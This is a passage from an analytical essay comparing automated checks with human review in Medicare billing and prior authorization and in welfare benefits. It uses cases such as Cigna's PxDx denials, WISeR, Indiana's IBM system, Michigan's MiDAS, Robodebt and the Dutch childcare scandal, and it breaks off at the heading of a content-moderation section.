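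If documentation problems account for 68% of the $28.83 billion, about $9.2 billion remains, or 2.1% of payments. In these cases, reviewers had enough documentation to judge the claim and found another fault, such as an unnecessary service or a wrong code. This figure doesn't measure fraud, since a wrong code may be a mistake. Fraud could also exceed this amount. Some of the missing records may belong to services that nobody provided, and a provider who writes a false note to match a false claim can pass review, since reviewers do not normally examine the patient.

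Only a reviewer could have caught most of these problems, because the automated edits never had the records. Spotting an unsigned certificate takes no clinical judgment, and software could do it if it could read the file, but deciding whether a patient could have recovered at home takes a good deal of clinical judgment.

### Diagnosis codes worth money

In Medicare Advantage, CMS pays an insurer more for a member with heart failure than for a healthy member of the same age, and it learns about the heart failure from diagnosis codes that the insurer submits. To test these codes, reviewers check the medical records of a random sample of members. From the latest sample of 930 people, CMS estimated that 6.09% of payments, or $23.67 billion, were improper. Most of the errors were diagnoses that the insurer's documents did not support.

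CMS also audits individual insurers' contracts, but until recently it recovered little. Its audits of 2007 data found average overpayments of well over 10% on most of the 37 contracts it examined. It recovered $13.7 million, because it reclaimed only the overpayments for the 7,437 people in the sample. Audits of about 200 contracts found $13.5 million in overpayments for 2014 and $11.2 million for 2015. In 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every plan annually and apply the error rates it found to more of each plan's members.

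Careful chart review helps whichever side tells the reviewer what to look for. Insurers also use it, searching members' records for diagnoses that no doctor put on a claim, because each one they add can raise what Medicare pays them. MedPAC reports that for 2% to 3% of all Medicare Advantage members, every diagnosis that raised the payment came solely from these searches.

For 2018 data, CMS directs its auditors to that group and to the members whose payments a model predicts an audit would reduce most. Software narrows the search, and people then read the records. The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has audited in a similar way, looking for members with an acute stroke on a physician's claim but no matching hospital stay. Software can run that comparison on every member. People having a stroke normally go to hospital, and in these cases the record often shows an old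 stroke that the doctor should have coded differently.

Chart audits also don't catch the extra money an insurer collects by recording its members' illnesses more thoroughly than traditional Medicare does, because auditors will approve the diagnoses if they are in the records. MedPAC therefore treats this higher "coding intensity" as a separate problem.

### Going to the address

Site visits can reveal some problems that automated checks miss. *South Florida Suppliers' Compliance with Medicare Standards* (2007) describes OIG's unannounced visits to 1,581 suppliers of wheelchairs, oxygen equipment and similar goods. At 491 (31%), inspectors found no business at the address or nobody there during business hours. All had enrolled in Medicare and could send it claims.

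CMS revoked the billing rights of the 491 suppliers. OIG's 2008 follow-up reported that 243 appealed and got a hearing, and that hearing officers reinstated 222. Two-thirds of the reinstated suppliers later had their billing rights revoked again or deactivated. The hearing officers had no set criteria for the evidence a supplier needed to produce. They used their discretion generously, and in many cases the inspectors' first finding seems to have been the better one.

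These results are old and come from an area that OIG chose because of its reputation for fraud, but the weakness persists. GAO's *Medicare*, published in November 2026, found that equipment suppliers might still be able to get around the enrollment screening. CMS had identified the gap but had not assessed how likely anyone was to exploit it or how much harm would follow. The same month, CMS proposed a rule that would make it easier to refuse or revoke enrollment for suspected fraud (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*).

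Hospices have had closer attention because CMS worried about how fast new ones were opening. It stepped up its review of their claims in six states, and by June 2025 it had put 668 hospices through medical review and revoked the enrollment of 122 (18%). That rate is high, but these hospices were already under suspicion as a group, so it is a poor guide to the rate among other hospices.

### Patterns that no single chart contains

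A reviewer who reads one chart at a time could miss overbilling, because each visit may look ordinary even when the total is implausible. Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, added up the time that each physician's billed services normally require. About 2,300 physicians had billed for more than 100 hours a week on traditional Medicare patients alone.

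Matsumoto (2020) replied that the summary data Fang and Gong used can overstate how many services a physician performed, and that checking detailed claims would clear some of the physicians they flagged. Better data could correct these false flags without anyone visiting a clinic.

Since 2011, CMS has used its Fraud Prevention System to scan claims for unusual billing. The system ranks suspicious cases and sends them to investigators, who can read records, visit premises and interview patients. CMS also uses the system's findings to create new edits. *CMS Stops $1.6 Billion in Fraudulent Medicare Lab Payments* (McClallen, 2026), published in August 2026 by the conservative site Townhall, reported that CMS had used AI-driven detection to halt $1.6 billion in payments to laboratories. A halted payment is still only a suspected fraud, and the total does not show how many of the laboratories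 were honest.

GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) found that the system's leads started about 20% of the investigations by Medicare's main anti-fraud contractors in 2015 and 2016. This is still the best official figure on where investigations begin, though it is almost a decade old. MedPAC now says only that "many" begin with the system's leads. The other 80% came from sources that included complaints, referrals from other agencies and the contractors' own analysis of claims, so they did not all begin with human suspicion. Still, 20% is far above the 3% of workplace frauds that ACFE traced to automated monitoring. Medicare has an advantage over most employers here because it receives a billion claims a year in a standard format and can compare each provider with thousands of others.

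### What audits save, and who pays for them

Medicare's recovery auditors read the records behind paid claims and keep a share of what they recover. They saved $227.8 million in fiscal 2024, equal to less than 1% of the $28.83 billion in improper payments. That comparison alone makes reading the records look like a poor use of money.

*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2024) studied an earlier period, when these auditors concentrated on hospital admissions that might have been unnecessary. It compared similar hospitals near the borders between audit regions, where auditors differed in strictness. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the saving came from admissions that hospitals no longer made because they expected an auditor to question them, and a smaller part came from recovered money.

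Fewer admissions could mean that hospitals were sending sick people home. To test this, Shi used a 2013 rule under which auditors would generally not challenge a stay if it was expected to cross two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency room at 1 a.m. had to stay almost a day longer to qualify than one who arrived at 11 p.m., so auditors were more likely to challenge the later patient's admission. Hospitals admitted fewer of the later arrivals, and Shi found no evidence that this harmed their health. The result applies to borderline patients, and more aggressive audits might affect people who do need a bed.

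Hospitals' administrative costs rose, mostly at the start, and some of the money went on software that checks whether an admission counts as medically necessary. The threat of human review thus led hospitals to add another automated check, one that runs while someone can still change the decision.

### Needed care that insurers refuse

Everything so far concerns payments that should not have been made. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to deny coverage too often, because they keep what they don't spend. They require prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment, for many services.

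For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022), OIG randomly sampled 250 denied prior authorization requests and 250 denied payment requests from one week of June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Physicians and coding experts read the files and concluded that 13% of the denied authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the denied payment requests met both those rules and the insurers' own billing rules.

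The causes included both human and software errors. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare does not use, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. OIG found that some payments were refused because of outdated or faulty software programming, and others because staff overlooked a document during a manual review. A second reader caught both kinds of mistake.

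*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or part. Patients or doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed roughly 81% of those they reconsidered.

About four in five appeals succeed, but the share of all refusals that are wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, because most refusals are never appealed. Of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 lead to an appeal, and 93 of those appeals succeed. Nobody looks again at the other 885. If all 885 were correct, insurers wrongly refused 93 requests, or 9%. If all 885 were mistaken, insurers wrongly refused 978, or 98%.

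People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, which would put the true error rate well below 81%. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know that they can. OIG's random sample doesn't depend on who appeals, and its 13% would be 130 refusals in 1,000. The two results would be consistent if the insurers were wrong about 37 of the 885 refusals that nobody contested. But the results come from different years and use different tests, so this only illustrates how a high reversal rate is compatible with a modest error rate.

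A reversal doesn't prove the first decision was wrong either. The doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the first refusal was reasonable given what was in the file at the time. A lenient second reviewer can also overturn a sound decision, as the South Florida hearings showed.

### Three hundred thousand signatures

In one of the best-known disputes over automated denial, doctors at the private insurer Cigna signed the refusals. Cigna used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checked the test on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the test and diagnosis did not match, the software put the claim in a batch for a company doctor to reject. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, obtained internal records for ProPublica showing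 that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 refusals. A former Cigna doctor described submitting them 50 at a time. No one can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors had no more information than the software and did not use their discretion to overrule it. One patient, himself a physician, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that his doctor had ordered. He contested the refusal, and an outside reviewer decided in his favour.

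Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests, that it matched codes without using artificial intelligence, and that it could not deny anyone care because it ran after treatment. The last point is fair, although the patient may be left with the bill. Cigna's description of PxDx as a simple matching tool is also plausible. If it is accurate, the decision came from a rule-triggered check, and the doctor's signature made it look like the result of a doctor's review.

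The records do not show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Many may have been correct under the policy's terms, and a careful reviewer might have refused the same claims.

### Laws that reserve the refusal for a clinician

Several states have since passed laws on who may deny care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care on medical grounds. Texas bars firms that review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

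Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the problem at Cigna, where a licensed physician issued every refusal. But a regulator would need evidence of what the physician did, such as the time spent, the records opened and how often the physician disagreed with the software. A physician who agrees with the software 50,000 times in a row may be right each time, but a regulator would have reason to ask whether the physician reviewed the claims.

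All three laws protect against false flags but not misses, since they still let software approve claims on its own. That is defensible because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs money, though the Michigan oncologist's patients show that approval can hurt people too. The laws also have limited reach, because federal law largely displaces state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans and of employers that insure their own staff, and state insurance law does not govern traditional Medicare.

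### WISeR, the first year

Until 2026 traditional Medicare seldom required doctors to get approval in advance. Where it did, spending fell by 85% for certain braces between 2021 and 2024 and by 79% for scheduled ambulance rides over ten years. In January 2026 CMS extended the approach to treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors must either request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. In each state a technology company conducts the reviews with the help of AI.

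The companies' incentives worry critics most. Each company receives a percentage of the spending it prevents, adjusted for its performance. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes two safeguards in CMS's rules: a human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard works only when someone appeals. If WISeR patients appeal as rarely as Medicare Advantage members, a company would keep its fee for most of its wrong denials unless CMS caught them another way. CMS has said it will also penalise inappropriate denials.

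The clinician's review seems to matter. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites early Texas figures from the Washington Post, in which the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% once physicians had reviewed the rest. The physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first stage, or 58%. Unlike the reversals in Medicare Advantage, these approvals did not depend on a patient appealing.

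These figures cover one state over a short period. The physicians may have noticed something in the file that the first stage missed, received new documents, or been more lenient. The figures also do not measure the other kind of error, because they do not show whether anyone reviewed the 62% again.

The launch went badly by most accounts. Between January and March, CMS sent letters confronting four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain records of the programme. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) described delays, denials and reports of harm to patients in about 1,000 pages of those records. Doctors and patients gave similar accounts to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and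 Delays*, while federal officials defended prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. These complaints show that something went wrong, but not how common the problems were, because people whose requests went through smoothly had little reason to write to anyone. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to end the programme.

Since June, providers with at least 80% of their requests approved can skip the process for a year, according to *WISeR Model* (2026), a page by Virtix Health, the company that handles Washington state. The exemption spares honest doctors a lot of paperwork, but it is also a new trigger. A clinic could in principle qualify with a run of easy cases and then change what it does.

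*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the first study of WISeR's effects, which Neprash and Barnett published in JAMA in October 2026. Over the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20% compared with other states, while untargeted services did not change significantly. The data included patients outside Medicare, whom WISeR does not cover, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been steeper.

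The study cannot separate needed care from unneeded care, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges. Some of the injections not given would probably have done nothing for the patient, and others may have been useful but not worth the paperwork to a busy clinic. A count of procedures cannot distinguish these cases, so someone would have to find the patients who went without, read their charts and ask how their backs are.

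## Welfare benefits: does the rule fit the claimant?

People claiming food aid or unemployment pay usually fill in the form alone, often during the crisis that led to the claim, whereas a hospital has a billing department to get its codes right. Claimants must then report every change in income, rent or household. Welfare agencies rely on rule-triggered checks to decide who qualifies and to detect these changes, and a false flag can cost a family its food money for the month.

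### Matches, deadlines and automatic letters

In data matching, a computer compares what a claimant has reported with records from employers, the tax office or border authorities, and flags any difference. A deadline is a simpler trigger. The system closes the case if a renewal form or payslip has not arrived in time. Some systems also calculate what the claimant seems to owe and send a demand for it.

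Each of these checks relies on an inference that may be wrong. Two records can differ because someone lied, or because one covers a week and the other a year. A form can be missing because the family no longer needs help, or because the agency lost it.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for 23,000 families after data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. HMRC was short of experienced staff and had removed a check against payroll records, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*, which describes an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. A parent whose British employer pays her every month has probably not moved abroad. A caseworker could have learned about her job with a phone call, but a second data match could also have revealed it.

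In Australia, software monitors whether jobseekers attend appointments and look for work. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that the software unlawfully cancelled payments in 964 cases between April 2022 and July 2024. The law had changed to let officials weigh each person's circumstances before cancelling, but the software kept cancelling automatically. The subtitle of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, "when the law is changed but the system isn't", describes this fault.

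A caseworker can ask for the missing payslip, learn that the claimant was in hospital on the day of the interview, or find the birth certificate that the family sent two years ago. A caseworker sitting beside an applicant can also notice that she has entered her yearly rent in the box for monthly rent, and get it corrected before any check runs. Statistics on overturned decisions leave out errors prevented this way.

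### Indiana takes away the caseworker

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, described the state's welfare system as full of errors, fraud and poor service, and he thought caseworkers were part of the problem. Officials worried that personal relationships between staff and recipients invited collusion. In one case, a caseworker had worked with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. In December 2006 the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals online and by phone.

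Until then, each family had a local caseworker who guided it through the process. Under the new system, staff took tasks from a computerised queue, and an applicant who called twice spoke to two different people. A single missing document could lead to a refusal, and the letter did not specify the mistake.

IBM introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Performance was so poor that the state halted the rollout, leaving 59 of the 92 counties automated. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares them with the other counties, leaving out the two most populous. Food aid enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups for years before the rollout, so a gap that opened just afterwards was probably due to the new system. The recession was pushing up enrolment across the state at the time, and the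 falls in the table are relative to the counties that kept their caseworkers.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Enrolment after one year | Change in monthly exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for families with children (TANF) | 6 months | 24% lower | 1.05 points higher |
| Food aid (SNAP) | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 0.74 points higher |
| Health insurance (Medicaid) | 12 months | 4% lower | 0.04 points higher, which could be chance |

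Programmes that required more frequent renewal lost more people. Wu and Meyer could test whether this was because people on cash aid are poorer and less able to cope with paperwork, since 88% of them also received food aid and Medicaid. Among people who were on all three programmes before the change, cash aid enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years and food aid enrolment by 4.2%, while Medicaid enrolment hardly changed. The same people were much more likely to lose cash aid, which demanded the most paperwork.

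Different kinds of people dropped out at application and at renewal. People who started on food aid in the automated counties had past incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison would predict and were more often disabled, so the system had mainly kept out applicants who were somewhat better off. The people who left food aid at renewal were instead needier, with past incomes 7.9% lower than expected and a higher rate of disability. Wu and Meyer suggest that difficult paperwork deters both the least needy, who can manage without the benefit, and the most needy, who can't complete the forms. The least needy are more common among new applicants, and the most needy among people who have relied on the benefit for a long time.

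Some of the people kept out were probably not entitled to benefits. Audits of randomly chosen food aid cases show that the share of overpaid cases in Indiana fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. But the audits don't identify counties, so they don't show whether IBM's system caused the fall. They also cover only active cases, which excludes a disabled woman who lost her food aid over a missing form. An agency that judged itself by these audits alone could improve its score by wrongly cutting people off.

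The comparison between counties can't show how much of the damage came from losing caseworkers, because the same counties got overloaded call centres and stricter treatment of errors at the same time. About 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009. Far fewer people might have lost benefits if the call centres had been well staffed under the same rules, or if the existing staff had been required to telephone claimants before closing their cases.

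People were still involved in the process. State officials made the final eligibility decisions, and the people who answered the phones sometimes recommended early refusals to make their processing times look better. The state's later lawsuit against IBM described a woman with terminal cancer who missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital. She called to explain, but whoever took the call evidently could not or did not act on what she said, and she lost her benefits.

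Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The system compared claims with employers' wage reports and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two seemed to conflict. If a claimant did not answer in time, perhaps because the questions had gone to an online account they no longer used, the agency could find that they had committed fraud without anyone on staff looking at the case.

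After a public outcry, Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results separately for cases the computer decided alone and cases it referred to an investigator.

| How the agency first decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
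|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher figure of 93% still circulates, but it comes from a partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported before the rest of the cases were finished.

The program determined which cases reached an investigator, so the gap of 41 percentage points may reflect differences between the cases as well as any effect of adding a person. If the program sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence of fraud, those findings would have held up better even if the investigators had done nothing. The investigators also have a poor record, having taken part in nearly 10,000 fraud findings that the state later withdrew.

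In most of the reversals, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to defraud anyone. Wage records can show an overpayment but not intent, because someone who misread a question about gross and net pay leaves the same mismatch as someone who lied. The computer had no data on intent, so a better formula for comparing wages would not have fixed the problem.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the reversals among cases that had involved staff. The agency had by then reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 15% of the reversals, or about 1,030 cases, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. That is 7% of all the cases reviewed, which gives a rough idea of how often a conversation changes the result. In another 7.5% of the reversals,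 the decisive information had arrived after the original decision and nobody had gone back to consider it.

Of the reversals, 72% happened because the agency had taken the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 by mid-February and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those when they claimed benefits. Staff were involved in these cases, so having an investigator had not stopped the agency from relying on an invalid calculation.

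The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Michigan then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which many employers would not do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been hiding earnings. The reversal rates measure how often the state could not support its findings, and the number of cleared people who were innocent is unknown.

Michigan now requires staff to review every accusation of fraud. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer for claimants said that people with similar problems were still calling every day. These calls suggest that the requirement hasn't ended the problem, though they don't measure the new error rate.

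### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale. Its income support payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual figure from the employer. When a recipient did not supply pay details, the scheme that became known as Robodebt, first piloted in 2015, divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

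Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 in that fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) Ana works for the first half of the year and earns $2,000 a fortnight, or $26,000 in all. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $500 in each, a total of $6,500.

The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. On that income, Ana's benefit would have fallen by half of $900, or $450, leaving her $50. Although she owes nothing, the system calculates that it overpaid her $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850.

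Averaging also hides real overpayments. Ben is on the benefit all year and earns nothing except $2,000 in one fortnight, which he doesn't report. He should have received no benefit that fortnight, so he owes $500. But $2,000 spread over the year is only $77 a fortnight, below the $100 at which the benefit starts to fall, so the system finds no debt. The same calculation wrongly flags Ana and misses Ben's debt. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because averaging works only for people whose pay is steady.

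Many people on benefits don't have steady pay. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the official inquiry, points out that averaging is particularly unsuited to students because the academic and tax years don't coincide. A student who works full-time over the summer and studies for the rest of the year is in much the same position as Ana.

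That inquiry, the Robodebt Royal Commission, described the earlier process in its July 2023 report. A mismatch between tax data and a recipient's declared income was a reason to open the file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely. Compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and could use their legal powers to obtain information from employers, according to a passage of the report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. For Ana, a single payslip or a call to her old employer would have settled the matter. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax data without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

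The old method also had limits, because officers looked only at the most suspicious files and nobody knows how many overpayments they missed in the rest. Automation let the department act on far more mismatches, but it issued the extra debt notices without gathering more facts. *Accountability and justice*, the report of an Australian Senate inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The report also records that the government pursued around 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors.

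The Commission's overview, reposted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Anyone who worked through Ana's case on paper would have seen the flaw without opening a claimant's file. The earlier reviews had protected people from it one at a time by finding out what they earned and when.

### Meals that nobody ate

Ana and the Michigan claimants suffered because they were wrongly flagged. In Minnesota, fraudsters exploited the opposite weakness, a payment system that accepted the numbers they submitted without checking them.

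The US government pays for meals for children from low-income families through state agencies. In Minnesota, the education department paid non-profit sponsors, which submitted claims based on the number of meals and were supposed to supervise the sites serving them. When schools closed in March 2020, federal officials let families collect meals to eat at home and let monitors check sites remotely. Both changes made sense in a pandemic, but they meant that a site could look legitimate without children eating there, and that inspectors had less reason to visit and count them.

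One sponsor, Feeding Our Future, received about $3.4 million in federal funds in 2019 and nearly $200 million in 2021. Federal prosecutors put the fraud at about $250 million and said that one restaurant had claimed to feed 5,000 children a day, seven days a week. That would mean serving a child about every seven seconds over a ten-hour day. Participants supported their claims with invoices and lists of children, and they took the names on one list from a random-name website.

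Invented paperwork could be made to match, but the totals were harder to disguise. State staff questioned how the number of sites and meals could be growing so quickly, and during 2020 the department began to delay and refuse applications for new sites.

Feeding Our Future sued the department in November 2020, accusing it of discriminating against a non-profit that served minority communities. In early 2021 the department stopped its payments to the organisation. At a hearing that April, the judge questioned whether the department had the legal authority to do so, and it started paying again. The department later said the court had forced it to resume payments, but the judge replied publicly that he had never ordered this. Officials also took their concerns to the FBI, but the payments continued until agents raided the organisation in January 2022.

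The staff had strong reason for suspicion but little proof. An implausible total might justify a visit, but it does not show which of 5,000 meals were invented, and the relaxed monitoring rules had reduced the opportunities to find out. The sponsor also had a lawyer and a court date. Minnesota's legislative auditor nevertheless concluded in a 2024 review that the department had missed warning signs before and during the pandemic, had not made full use of its powers, and had even asked Feeding Our Future to look into complaints about itself.

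This case is weaker evidence for human judgment than it first appears, because a cap based on the number of children living near each site would have flagged a restaurant that claimed to feed 5,000 children a day. But the fraudsters could have responded by spreading their claims across more sites with smaller numbers, and someone would have had to watch the sites at lunchtime to catch them.

### A million reviews of Universal Credit

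Britain has chosen to have more people check benefit claims. Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people, pays monthly, based largely on what claimants report. In 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set up Targeted Case Review, in which staff contact claimants, ask for evidence such as bank statements and check whether the payment is right. DWP says these reviews are not fraud investigations.

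The latest detailed results are in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) and run to March 2025.

| Year to March | Reviews | Claims with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24,180 | 32% |
| 2024 | 202,130 | 24% |
| 2025 | 923,630 | 20% |

Errors include underpayments as well as overpayments. DWP planned to have 5,930 full-time reviewers by the end of this period. If all of them had worked for the whole of the last year, each would have completed about 156 reviews, or three a week. DWP was still recruiting, so the real pace was faster, but it left time for an exchange with the claimant, which Cigna's batch refusals did not.

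According to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, the programme began with lower-risk claims from the pandemic. It reached different claims as it grew, so the falling share of errors doesn't show that reviewers became less careful or claimants more honest. None of these groups was a random sample, so the 20% figure can't be applied to Universal Credit as a whole.

DWP values the errors found by March 2025 at £1.168 billion, of which £581 million had reached the public finances by then. The rest is overpayments that DWP expects would otherwise have continued. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the £581 million exceeded DWP's forecast of £525 million, although reviewers found errors in a smaller share of claims in the last year than the 24% DWP had expected.

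Over the same period, Universal Credit overpayments fell from 12.4% of spending in 2023–24 to 9.7% in 2024–25. They fell again to 8.5% in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), which draws on DWP's yearly statistical sample of claims. The reviewers' savings could explain at most about 0.7 of the 2.7 percentage point fall in 2024–25. They saved £478 million that year, counting money in the year it would have been paid out, while Universal Credit cost £65.3 billion.

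The reviews may also have encouraged claimants to report changes sooner, much as Medicare's auditors led hospitals to admit fewer borderline patients. A change in who was claiming probably explains more of the fall in fraud and error. The *Welfare trends report* (2026) from the OBR, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, finds that most of the earlier rise came from people who made new claims during the pandemic, when DWP had temporarily relaxed its procedures. The rate fell as they became a smaller share of claimants, and new anti-fraud policies also helped.

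Some of the remaining errors don't need a reviewer. In 2025–26, DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million across the benefits it measured because it didn't account for income from other benefits, even though it has records of who receives them. DWP classes some of these cases as the claimant's error. The National Audit Office has disagreed with this since 2018–19 and says better use of the department's data could reduce such overpayments significantly.

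Reviews also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In 2024–25, reviewers contacted roughly 736,000 claimants whose payments were correct. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They expect the programme to reach millions more. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes what repeated reviews did to her. DWP carried them out although it knew that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Hers is only one account, but it shows harm that the savings figures don't include.

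Better selection would spare some people with correct claims from review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing an AI model to choose which claims to review, and that DWP says staff will continue to make every decision. How DWP presents those cases to staff will matter. For an earlier DWP algorithm, Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* found that caseworkers received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and did not see the scores. This makes it harder for a score to bias the caseworker. It also provides the comparison that was missing in Michigan, because the same caseworkers review both kinds of case without knowing which is which.

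### Dutch officials and the childcare allowance

In the Netherlands, officials who could look into individual cases made matters worse. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and settled the accounts later. After a publicised fraud by organised gangs in 2013, the authority became far more aggressive. When investigators suspected a childminding agency, they could stop the allowance for all the parents who used it. In 2014 they did this to about 300 families at one agency in Eindhoven.

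The authority also read the law as all or nothing. Suppose a year's childcare cost €13,000, of which the allowance covered €12,000 and the parents owed €1,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €700 of their share, the authority could demand the entire €12,000 back. Officials labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, some of whom lost their homes.

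From 2013 the authority used a model that scored applications for risk, with foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they received no explanation of the score, which invites automation bias. But people had decided, without input from a model, to treat an agency's customers as a group and to reclaim a whole year's money over a small shortfall.

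Other reviewers did not correct this for years. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, reviewed the Eindhoven case and told her superiors in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they did not act on it. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

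More discretion therefore does not solve the problem by itself. The Dutch officials used their discretion to extend suspicion from an agency to its customers, the parents. They had little reason to look for facts in a parent's favour, and most of the parents, unlike Feeding Our Future, had no lawyer to make the officials do so.

### Simple programmes and complex ones

Research comparing unemployment insurance across American states found that automation was associated with fewer payment errors where a state's programme was simple and more where it was complex. States choose when and how to automate, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between their agencies, but it fits the cases above. Software adds up wages more reliably than a tired clerk. But the more a decision depends on when someone earned the money, why they left the job or what they understood the form to mean, the more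 likely it is that the deciding fact was never recorded in a field.

A government can therefore reduce errors by simplifying the benefit as well as by hiring caseworkers. If Australia had based its payments on annual income, dividing Ana's pay by 26 would not have harmed her, but she would have received far less help when she lost her job. Britain's child benefit requires much less information than Universal Credit, but HMRC still needed to know whether the family had left the country.

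## Content moderation: what does the post mean?

Insurers and welfare agencies often make mistakes because a fact never reached their records. A social media platform has the whole post on its servers, but it often lacks the context that gives the post its meaning, such as the news that day, the slang of one town or an old quarrel between two users.

### From upload to appeal

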